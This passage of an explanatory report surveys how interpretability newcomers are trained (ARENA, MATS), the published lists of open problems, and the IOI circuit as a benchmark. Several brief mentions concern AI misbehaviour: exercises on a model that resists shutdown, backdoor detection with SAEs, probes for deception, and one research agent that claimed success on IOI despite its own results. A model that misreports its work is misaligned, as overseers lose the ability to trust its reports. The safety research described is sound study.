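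In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall says he looks for active topics and for exercises that teach both theory and coding without needing much computing power. He also prefers to start from existing code. The IOI exercises grew out of Nanda's demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, whose code Nanda meant to be "easy to copy and paste into your own projects". The exercises on function vectors began with a demonstration notebook from NDIF and double as an introduction to NNsight.

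McDougall decided against a set on causal tracing, another way of intervening on activations, because few people still worked on it and he thought students would find it unsatisfying, since it mostly requires carefully following an exact procedure. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to keep a class motivated, but researchers need the same care to tell whether a result is right, and a course built around satisfying results gives students less practice at it.

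The course has grown mainly by adding material. Between the January and June 2026 runs, the interpretability week gained two topics, activation oracles and attribution graphs (the feature graphs that circuit-tracer draws), and dropped none. McDougall's *New ARENA material* (2026) also introduced a separate chapter on alignment science. In its five sets, students examine models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, test whether a model that resists shutdown is misaligned or just confused, and trace which steps of a model's reasoning affect its answer. They also control a model's persona with steering vectors and build an AI agent that searches other models for bad behaviour.

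These exercises are much closer to safety researchers' concerns than completing a sentence about John and Mary. Some also teach scepticism. In one, students have to work out why a steering experiment failed. Students who take the course today can learn to study deception or misalignment, though they will probably still begin with GPT-2.

### From an exercise to a paper

McDougall himself took the path from exercise to research. He built the IOI exercises and also led *Copy Suppression* (2023), with Conmy, Nanda and others. The paper uses the same model as Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small, but goes well beyond the IOI task. It examines one attention head that they had found in the IOI circuit, where it works against the right answer, and shows that in ordinary text the head similarly lowers the score of words that have already appeared.

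Hackathons, in which small teams have a few days to finish a project, are another way into the field. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo began *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023) at one run by Apart Research. They used activation patching to find a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps the model choose "an" over "a". Their model and task differed from those in the indirect object identification (IOI) experiment, but they kept its form, a short prompt with one correct next token.

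With Neel Nanda as their mentor, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak looked for the circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions (2023). They used a model that came with TransformerLens and had four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The correct answer in their task was a single token.

Kaieda, who was working through ARENA in the summer of 2026, planned articles on the effect of removing an attention head from GPT-2 and on two tools that give conflicting results about which heads matter. Kaieda used Claude Code to help set up experiments that went beyond the exercises, and could have asked it to work on almost any open-weight model, but chose GPT-2 for the first of these articles. Memory also affects the choice of model. Kaieda suggests that readers without enough of it could skip the parts of the SAE set that use Gemma and focus on those that use GPT-2.

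These cases show that some people take this path, but not how many. Nobody seems to have tracked which models and tasks a whole class of students chose afterwards.

ARENA also quickly turns new research into exercises. Fellows at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with senior researchers for about three months, presented their projects at a symposium on 22 August 2025 (MATS, 2025). By 1 March 2026, ARENA had based exercises on three of these projects, which covered the steps of a model's reasoning, broad misalignment after narrow training, and an auditing agent called Petri. None of the three is about a circuit in GPT-2, so the 2026 exercises may lead to quite different first papers than the 2023 exercises did.

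### How Nanda's advice has changed

In his starting guide of December 2022, Nanda advised readers to understand transformers well enough to write their own GPT-2 and to learn the standard techniques. They would then choose an original research problem from his list of 200.

His 2025 guide puts much less weight on preparation. He advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then try throwaway projects of one to five days, and only later take on full projects in sprints of a week or two. He most wants them to avoid staying in the first stage, reading papers and finishing tutorials until they feel ready. He argues that people learn research mainly by doing it, starting with the skills that give quick feedback, and can fill gaps in their knowledge when a project exposes them. If ARENA's older sets take as long as the newer ones, the interpretability chapter alone would take 12 to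 24 days, so anyone following this advice would have to skip a good part of it.

This advice should make any particular set of exercises less influential. It could also make libraries and ready-made parts more important, because someone with five days for a project can't spend three of them getting a model to load.

Nanda's reading lists have dated quickly. His 2022 list of favourite papers came before the main work on SAEs for language models. In July 2024 he replaced it with a list that had a section on SAEs and still included the IOI paper. Eight months later his team gave SAE research a lower priority. A reader who started with the new list in autumn 2024 could have finished a first SAE project just as Nanda was losing confidence in the method. An annotated list does record the author's opinion at the time, so readers can compare it with later ones.

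Other introductions direct readers to many of the same resources. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 lines* refers beginners to Nanda's talks or the IOI paper and then has them load GPT-2 small. *Useful starting code for interpretability* recommends Nanda's demonstration notebook and ARENA's. GPT-2 small also appears in university teaching. Riemenschneider (2024) taught a session called *GPT-2 small* at Heidelberg, where he used the model for probing, with logistic regression on 1,000 English sentences.

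### How many people train, and what they do next

In mid-2026, ARENA and MATS each took roughly one applicant in twenty. ARENA had 571 applications for its May and June run, and 26 people finished. It uses a coding test and interviews to select people who can program well and are likely to work on AI safety. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

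ARENA surveys participants before the first day and on the last. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* says that their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They estimated that learning the interpretability material equally well on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks instead of one. Both results are self-reported, and nobody tested the participants' skills. At the end, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about through the course.

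Interpretability is popular with ARENA's participants. ARENA reported that 15 of 29 named it as their favourite part of the course in the run that began in January 2026, and 9 of 26 did so in the next run. One participant in the later run asked whether the course should emphasise it less, given the industry's changing priorities. The reports do not give the share of participants who went on to work in interpretability.

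MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment, either in a job or independently. During or after the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share of all alumni doing so would be 36%. Interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue with research, but MATS didn't publish a number.

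Later figures are also high. MATS (2026) reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though according to its call for applications, this figure covers only people who finished before 2025. MATS also found that 61% of the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension, a longer phase for selected fellows, were working full-time on safety within five months of the extension ending. Many of these people would have gone into safety anyway, since they applied in order to do so. In 2025, 123 alumni replied to a MATS survey, and MATS warns in its analysis that their views of how much the programme helped are "not a controlled estimate".

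The share of interpretability within MATS seems to have fallen. MATS reports that interpretability featured in 52% of presentations in the winter of 2023–24, when there were 63 fellows. In the summer of 2025, 11 of at least 66 posters were in the interpretability track. A year later, MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows 8 of 34 groups doing empirical research working mainly on interpretability, compared with 11 on dangerous capabilities and 13 on controlling and overseeing AI. That count excludes Nanda's group. Part of the apparent drop comes from the change in measure, because a presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about it. Still, many newcomers now work on other topics in a programme that once helped to concentrate them on interpretability.

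### A common language and a few mentors

Shared training gives people a common vocabulary. Northeastern University's interpretability course opens with the review by Ferrando and colleagues for this reason, according to its *Foundations* page. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took their sample of papers from the same review, so its selection has affected both what some students read and how researchers measure the field. Vocabulary also tends to come with examples. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates the word "circuit" with curve detectors in an image model, induction heads and IOI. People who learned from it can easily discuss a new circuit with each other, but they may also expect the circuit to look like one of these three.

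Comparable skills make it easier to form teams and hire. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS alumni said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. Alumni also build the shared resources. For example, a member of the summer 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Self-study would provide few of these benefits, which are substantial for a young field.

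Mentors probably influence topics more than courses do, because they help choose the project. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. One alumnus wrote that the main benefit was absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world, including an understanding of transformers that the alumnus still used in research. Mentors also choose whom to accept. Of the five scores MATS gave applicants in 2026, mathematical skill best predicted whether an interpretability group would rank an applicant. Software engineering was the best predictor for groups working on control and oversight.

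A few people have much of this influence. Nanda or Conmy mentored the work behind six of the 11 interpretability posters in the summer of 2025. The three guest speakers in ARENA's interpretability week the following January, Nanda, Conmy and McDougall, all worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Students who hear only from one team will tend to share its judgement of which questions are promising.

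But this has not kept the field on its old topics. In 2025, Nanda's four groups of fellows worked on reasoning, broad misalignment, models that can tell when someone is testing them, and using SAEs to analyse data. A mentor who changes his mind can redirect a dozen newcomers within months, much faster than a software library or a textbook could. The risk is that they all abandon an approach too soon, because newcomers who depend on a mentor's approval would find it hard to continue alone.

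To reduce this dependence, programmes would need to add mentors with different views rather than ask existing mentors to supervise fewer people. The 2024 alumni found mentors with little time or experience less useful, so a programme that replaced busy, well-known mentors with a larger number of beginners could lose much of its value.

### Do alumni choose different topics?

No published evidence shows whether alumni of ARENA or MATS choose different topics from people who enter the field in other ways. The alumni surveys have no comparison group. Even if alumni did study GPT-2 or SAEs more often than others, they might have applied to the programmes because they already wanted to study them.

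MATS could use its own records to study how it influences its fellows' research. In the summer of 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list, and some of those who didn't get in will do safety research anyway. In two years, MATS could compare the papers of fellows and waitlisted applicants who had applied to the same mentor, counting only projects that began after the programme. If the fellows used the mentor's preferred models and methods much more often, the programme had probably influenced them. The comparison would somewhat overstate that influence if mentors had favoured applicants who already shared their interests, but MATS could check this against the research plans in people's applications.

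## Published lists of open problems and what became of them

By the end of 2025, three more lists had followed Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: one from Apollo Research, a review by about thirty researchers, and one from Google DeepMind. Together the four lists show how quickly experts changed their minds about what was worth doing. Nanda's list has a public record of which problems people attempted.

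### What Nanda put on his list

Nanda began publishing the problems in December 2022, with one post for each of nine categories. Jay Bailey copied them into a shared sheet, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could say what they were working on and link to finished work. Another volunteer, Kunvar, made a version that readers can filter by difficulty in Coda, an online document service. The list has 339 entries, more than the 200 in its title.

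| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Work out what one neuron in a one-layer model does |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Explain how a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Explain how a small model sorts a list |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | Find out how a model stores more features than it has dimensions |
| Training dynamics | 38 | Predict when a model will suddenly start to generalise |
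| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | Find cases where activation patching misleads |
| Image models | 18 | Look for neurons tied to artistic styles in an image generator |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Explain why an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that respond to LaTeX commands |

Nanda graded the problems by difficulty, from A to D. He guessed that someone with the basic skills could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks and would need at least several weeks for a B problem. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem was an ambitious idea that still needed planning. The Coda version has 64 entries at A, 169 at B, 91 at C and 15 at D. Nanda also starred the problems that excited him most, and said this was purely his own taste.

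Problem 3.1, "Sorting fixed-length lists", has grade A. The researcher trains a small transformer on sequences such as 4, 6, 2, 9 followed by the same numbers in order, and works out what algorithm it learned. Problem 8.12, at grade C, is to look for circuits "corresponding to longer term planning" in a model from the group CarperAI. CarperAI was training the model with human feedback, the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant, and had not yet released it, so nobody could start on the problem.

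Few of the other problems had such an obstacle. About a dozen entries need a language model with billions of parameters or one that was not yet available. Some others need a lot of computing power, for example to retrain an image classifier while saving checkpoints. The list doesn't specify hardware, but a beginner could probably have started at least nine in ten of the problems on a small model in a notebook. One of the exceptions involved a model with 11 billion parameters that TransformerLens did not support, and its entry includes the warning "Expect major infrastructure pain".

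At least 28 entries mention the IOI task or extend the IOI study. Nanda gave the worry that a model might be deceiving its users as a reason for doing interpretability, but only seven entries come close to it. They concern agents that learned the wrong goal and models trained with human feedback, and none is directly about detecting deception.

Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI*, his post on techniques and tooling, that researchers had only about three well-understood circuits in real language models. He thought the field might need at least 20 varied examples before it concentrated on automation or scalable methods, because otherwise nobody could tell whether those methods worked. On this view, a circuit in GPT-2 small was useful for safety as a test case for later methods, even if the behaviour it explained was harmless.

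### Which problems people took up

On 20 July 2023, about seven months after Nanda began posting, existing work was listed for 12 problems, according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a page on a play-money prediction market. The forecast there stood at 23% by the start of 2025, or about 78 problems.

By September 2025, 18 of the first 98 entries in Bailey's spreadsheet had existing work. Those 98 entries cover three whole categories and the start of a fourth. The grades below come from the Coda version, which gives each problem a single grade, whereas Nanda sometimes gave a range.

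| Group | Entries | With existing work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Superposition, first four entries | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Grade A | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Grade B | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| Grade C | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| Grade D | 2 | 0 | 0% |

For one more algorithmic problem, somebody typed the links over the problem's description, and including it would bring the total to 19.

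Algorithmic problems were probably popular because a small model trained on one task is quick to make, and the researcher knows the right answer to every input in advance. Seven were labelled beginner problems, and four of those had existing work. Without these seven, the share of grade A problems with existing work would fall to 27%, which is still higher than for the other grades but is only three problems out of 11.

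Neither readers nor forecasters anticipated this pattern. LessWrong readers' votes gave the post on toy language models a score of 39 and the post on circuits a score of 16, yet the spreadsheet lists no finished work on toy language models. In a second small market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, traders expected 27% of the solved problems to come from circuits, 17% from algorithmic problems and 14% from toy language models.

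The circuits category included five problems about larger models. Only one of them, how models add two-digit numbers, had existing work, and the linked studies were of small transformers trained to do arithmetic rather than of larger models.

### What the record leaves out

Some finished work is missing from the spreadsheet because people had to know the sheet existed, report their work in a comment and wait for someone to approve it. One C problem asks what certain heads in the IOI circuit do outside the IOI task, including the heads that work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* answered this for one such head in 2023, but the entry is still blank. The entries on code models and on four-layer models without MLPs do not mention the circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak found for Python documentation, although it would fit under either.

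This probably distorts the comparison between grades. A beginner who finishes a two-week project has good reason to add it to a public list, while experienced researchers who publish a paper may not bother. People may therefore have completed more of the C problems than the table shows.

The spreadsheet also counts a problem as having "existing work" if somebody found something relevant, which is a much lower standard than solving the problem. Contributors describe one entry as a partial solution and another as a paper that "may tackle" the problem, and the same explanation of addition appears under two problems.

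A link also does not show that the list prompted the work. Several entries point to research papers by people who may never have seen Nanda's posts. Someone could easily ask the people behind the 18 entries whether they had read the problem before they started.

### Apollo's list and the rise of SAEs

In mid-2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research had more project ideas than it could pursue, so it published them. The team thought that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of its projects were no longer at the frontier of research.

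Apollo's list has 46 ideas from five people, each tagged with its proposer's name. Half of the ideas (23) are in the category for sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs and transcoders. At least six ideas in other categories would also use these methods.

Some familiar choices remained. One contributor called GPT-2 "a classic candidate" for new transcoders, hoped people would also try even smaller models, and suggested IOI as a behaviour to explain with the transcoders. There were only a few ideas for image models, which had 18 entries on Nanda's list.

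Apollo's list had even less about safety than Nanda's. One idea was to test whether SAEs could reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) in a very small model, mainly to learn whether such methods could find a backdoor without any examples of the trigger. Another idea, for making SAEs faster, included monitoring as a possible use. The "applied interpretability" category was mostly about trying the methods on other kinds of model, such as an early image classifier, a speech recogniser and Mamba.

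People later did some of the projects. Apollo had proposed high-quality transcoders, software for tracing circuits through them and perhaps a web interface with Neuronpedia. By late 2025, circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia offered all of this. Another contributor wanted public benchmarks for SAEs, which SAEBench later provided. These needs were obvious, though, and the same people might have met them without the list.

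An Apollo researcher had wondered whether SAEs learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions, and a reader supplied part of an answer in the comments. The reader checked an SAE with 256,000 features trained on GPT-4 and found that only 286 had a near-opposite. The check was easy with access to that SAE, but outsiders could not have run it on a closed model like GPT-4.

### A review by thirty researchers

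Sharkey and colleagues first published their review in January 2025, and it appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. According to its announcement, Apollo Research synthesised the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The authors did not necessarily agree with everything in the review.

The review gives much more space to safety and practical uses than either earlier list, with sections on monitoring and auditing AI systems and on what the research could contribute to policy. But it is less useful to someone who wants to start a project soon. A reader of Nanda's list could pick an A problem and start with the suggested code, while a reader of the review would first have to turn a broad question into an experiment.

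Having 30 authors also reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but by less than one might expect, because the lists share contributors. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim had all contributed ideas to Apollo's list. Nanda was another of the 30, and his team at DeepMind wrote the next list.

### DeepMind starts from safety

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a list of promising research areas alongside its new strategy, which Nanda (2025) set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team began with ways interpretability might make advanced AI safer and worked back to the research each would need.

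For example, suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important code. Its developers would need to know whether it was pursuing a hidden aim or had made a mistake, because these call for very different responses. The team therefore wants better ways to explain individual incidents. It considers evidence about one action a more realistic goal than proof that a model is safe in general, which it does not expect interpretability to provide.

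The list has 11 areas, including low-compute probes that detect deception while a model is running, methods for drawing out information a model is hiding, and ways of using a model's internals to influence what it learns in training. One suggested project is to change what a model learns from fine-tuning without altering the training data or the score it is trained to improve. The team's examples involve Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all far more capable than GPT-2.

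SAEs appear in this list only as one of several tools for forming hypotheses about a model or finding patterns in large collections of text. Neither image models nor toy models trained on arithmetic have their own area. Two of Nanda's older ideas became more prominent. He had written ten entries about comparing two models to find their differences, and "model diffing" is now one of the 11 areas. He had also suggested using a language model to interpret other models, which he graded D because he had no good plan for it. By 2025 the team considered automated interpretability a priority, and in 2026 people were giving agents whole interpretability projects.

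### What a list can and cannot do

Lists seem to help outsiders start doing interpretability research. The spreadsheet links to a student's final project for a university course and to work from a hackathon. One person signed up for a problem as part of a BlueDot course and another for a bachelor's thesis. Without a list, these people might have spent much of their time looking for a question, whereas an experienced researcher could find one without help.

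The record on avoiding duplication is less encouraging. Nine of the first 98 problems had only a note, sometimes dating from 2023, that somebody was working on them. Such a note may deter others long after its writer has given up. The spreadsheet and the Coda version also came to show different sign-ups. In November 2023 someone signed up on the spreadsheet to study models trained on several arithmetic tasks, and two months later someone else chose the same problem in Coda. In April 2025 another person volunteered for five-digit addition, although an explanation had been online since October 2023. A second study can still be a useful check on the first, but the sign-up column was meant to help people avoid duplicating work.

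A list also favours problems that fit in a sentence or two. DeepMind's team calls understanding reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, "extremely neglected", and needed an appendix to explain why the usual methods struggle with one maths problem. Most of these methods examine how a model produces a single token and treat the earlier text as fixed. But the model might copy its final answer from the chain of thought, so the researcher has to find where in that chain the difficult step happened. That step could be noticing a mistake, choosing a new approach or checking the work.

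The amount of computation adds to the difficulty. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 steps in sequence to produce one token, but around 100,000 while writing 1,000 tokens. One partial solution is to have the model rewrite its reasoning many times, starting either just before or just after a chosen sentence. As a hypothetical example, if the model reached the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts from before the sentence and 70 of 100 from after it, the sentence probably mattered. This method identifies an important step, but the team admits that it cannot yet explain how the model carried it out. A beginner with two free weeks would reasonably choose an easier problem, such as explaining how a small model sorts a list.

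Experienced researchers also do short projects. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, DeepMind's team aims to check after two weeks of open-ended exploration whether it has found something true and useful. Nanda allowed the same amount of time for an A problem. But the team then looks for an objective test of the result, and may try another approach to the same problem. A newcomer working down a list of small problems has little reason to do either.

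Lists also go out of date, and Apollo's did so faster than Nanda's. Nanda stopped recommending his own list after about 19 months. Half of Apollo's ideas were about SAEs, and within roughly eight months of the list's publication, DeepMind's team had made SAE research a lower priority. Several of those ideas were for training SAEs better, which later tests suggested would do little for practical tasks. Apollo's proposal for public benchmarks has held up much better, since benchmarks helped reveal this problem.

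### Whether lists lead the field

SAEs were one of the biggest new topics, but they did not appear on a list until many people were already working on them, which is evidence against the idea that lists set the direction of research. Nanda had 45 entries on polysemanticity and superposition, the difficulty SAEs were meant to solve, and four of these were about getting rid of superposition. But he did not suggest the method that researchers took up in the autumn of 2023. Apollo put SAEs at the centre of its list in mid-2024, when the wave of new SAE designs was already under way.

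DeepMind's list came out closer to the start of a trend. In it, the team recommended training language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Five months later, Neuronpedia was hosting Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into text. But the list cited two earlier papers on the idea, so this research had already begun. The team had also supervised several of the studies it presented as examples for work on reasoning models.

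Lists probably influence newcomers' first projects more than the field's direction. Nanda's readers took on some of his small problems, and a few say so in the spreadsheet. Established researchers seem to have followed new results instead. DeepMind's list may have more effect than the earlier ones because Nanda also supervises MATS fellows, who can choose a topic from it and work on it with someone who recommended it. If so, it would be hard to separate the list's influence from the mentor's.

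## Standard tasks and benchmarks

IOI appeared in many entries on Nanda's list and has since become the usual test case for circuit research, along with small networks trained on arithmetic. Barez and colleagues count work on both among the studies that extended circuit research beyond image models.

Someone who invents a method for finding circuits has to show that it finds the right ones, but for most behaviours nobody knows the right circuit. The indirect object identification (IOI) task is a convenient test because researchers have already published a circuit for it. Working out another circuit by hand could take longer than inventing the method.

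### How the IOI circuit was found and checked

Wang and colleagues picked the task because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

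The team worked backwards from the answer using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. It alters only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination, rather than letting the change spread through everything that follows, so it shows which heads feed which. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, none repeated. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed the answer directly towards "Mary". The team then found four heads that influenced where those three attended, and continued back through the model in the same way.

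| Class | Heads | Role when John gives something to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record "John" at the word after its first appearance |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
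| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

To check the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit gap, a property they called faithfulness. They also checked minimality, meaning that no head is superfluous, and found that each head in the circuit accounted for at least 1% of the gap in some test.

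The circuit did less well on the third check, completeness. The team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared how much the performance of each dropped. The results were similar when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when it searched for sets that would make the results differ, the gaps differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

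A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit gap, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Only the completeness tests showed what the smaller circuit was missing. The team therefore could not use faithfulness scores alone to decide which circuit was the better explanation, yet faithfulness became the standard way to judge circuits.

### How the circuit became a reference answer

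In 2023 Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the IOI study, and several colleagues automated part of the work. Their method, ACDC, tests a model's connections by patching and removes those that make little difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that on IOI, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the original 26. To score methods more finely, the team wrote out the published circuit as 1,041 connections and treated these as the correct answer. The circuit had a logit gap of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model, so even a method with a perfect score would have recovered only an approximation.

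Other teams then used the same answer. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with the IOI study, but this doesn't show which of the two was wrong where they differed. To make the comparison fair, *IBCircuit* (2026) tests a method on two tasks that earlier papers had used, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 has to complete a range of years such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

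In July 2026, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with six circuit-finding algorithms, called IOI the most replicated task in the literature and used it to check that the algorithms worked. All six ran comfortably only on models the size of GPT-2 small. Two months later, *S^3martCirc* (2026) cited its recovery of the 2022 IOI circuit as a reason to trust its results on tasks with no known answer.

Each of these choices is reasonable, since the older methods have IOI scores to compare against. But a method can score well partly because its designers kept adjusting it until it found those 26 heads.

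Testing AI agents on published findings is also difficult because they may have already read the answers. Bai and colleagues gave a research agent ten published findings to replicate, including IOI, Greater-Than and modular addition. Five came from studies of GPT-2, and most of the others came from even smaller transformers. The agent that claimed success on IOI despite its own results was working on this set. The team also set ten open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. An agent cannot remember the answers to these, but the evaluators also have no reference circuit to compare with its results.

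### MIB, a benchmark with unfamiliar tasks

*MIB* came from a team that included people who had built NNsight and circuit-tracer. It uses four tasks, two chosen because researchers had studied them extensively and two because they had not. The paper warns that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning steady gains that hold only for those tasks.

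The benchmark's familiar tasks are indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The unfamiliar ones are multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small network trained to contain a known IOI circuit. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but only 6% of the colour questions and 3% of the science questions, so a researcher who stays with GPT-2 can study little in the benchmark besides IOI.

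One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as

(circuit − empty) ÷ (model − empty)

Each term is a logit gap, and "empty" means the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole model scores 1. The team calculates this score for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots the scores as a curve. The final score is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so lower is better.

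| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Gemma 2 2B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
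| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once, and the version with integrated gradients averages several such estimates. Information flow routes compares what one component writes with what another reads, without changing anything in the model.

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On indirect object identification (IOI), it worked as well on Llama as on GPT-2, though Llama has about 70 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that a method developed on a small model can work on a larger one. The task made more difference than model size. On Llama, the method scored 0.01 on IOI and a worse 0.22 on the harder science questions.

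The most thorough method, patching each connection in turn, performed best on IOI in GPT-2 small but poorly on the same task in Qwen. The team had to use fewer examples for this method because it is so slow, which may explain part of the drop. They also point out that testing connections one at a time can misjudge the effect of changing many together. The method was too slow to run on Gemma and Llama.

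The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result. In 17 + 25, for example, the model might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If a researcher replaces this with what the model stores for 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns where to look from labelled examples. Its replacements gave the predicted result 88% of the time for the answer to an easier science question in Gemma, averaged over layers, but only 31% of the time for whether to carry a one. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. For IOI, the team began with the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small and left later entrants to find the equivalent heads in the other models.

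### Errors in the reference circuits

The procedure that Wang and colleagues attributed to GPT-2 should fail if both names occur twice. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The circuit thus helped them predict a weakness, although they admitted that someone could have found it without the circuit.

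*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit did better than the whole model on prompts that repeat Mary's name, although an accurate copy should have made the model's mistakes. This happened because Wang and colleagues, when isolating the circuit, had kept the connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition and blocked those from every other word. The circuit could therefore detect that John's name was repeated, but not that Mary's was.

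The researchers then found circuits for prompts in which Mary's name appears two or three times. These circuits used all the original heads, plus 10 extra connections in one case and 20 in the other. The 2022 study had therefore identified the right heads for these prompts too, but not all the connections, and nobody could have seen this from the original sentences.

IOI is also unusual because GPT-2 small almost never gets it wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors. It found only 135 mistakes in 13,000 IOI prompts, compared with 1,027 in 3,000 prompts for the Python documentation task that Heimersheim and Janiak had studied. A circuit can therefore score very well on IOI without explaining any of the model's failures. The second track of *MIB* excludes prompts that the model gets wrong.

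In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness scores by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked whether the circuit with the higher score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. Four of their tasks came from ordinary language models with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, the documentation task, and predicting the letters of an acronym. Ten more came from small networks that other researchers had built to contain known circuits.

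The published IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99% of prompts. The published documentation circuit agreed with its model on only 34%, while circuits found by two of the four automated methods averaged 36% and 37%. A benchmark that scored methods by how much of the documentation circuit they recovered would give lower scores to methods that improved on it. Even the IOI circuit has no single agreed form, since Geng and colleagues wrote it as 963 connections instead of 1,041.

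Among pairs of circuits for the four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often than the other circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method that had produced them. The difference in these pairs was small, about one or two percentage points on average, and with only 100 test prompts some of the reversals may be noise.

The figures above come from replacing the removed signals with activations from other prompts. The results were much worse when the team changed the replacement. With zeros, on edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit, the score picked the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, slightly more often than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

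Geng and colleagues suspected that removing the rest of the model changes the conditions under which the remaining parts work. They took 100 wrong rankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the model's original signals. This reversed 96 of them, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. The team tried up to 50 sets of signals for each ranking, so some success was likely, but the results support their explanation. The results are also relevant to the IOI case, where the circuit outperformed its model because the researchers had blocked some signals.

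### Three explanations of one small network

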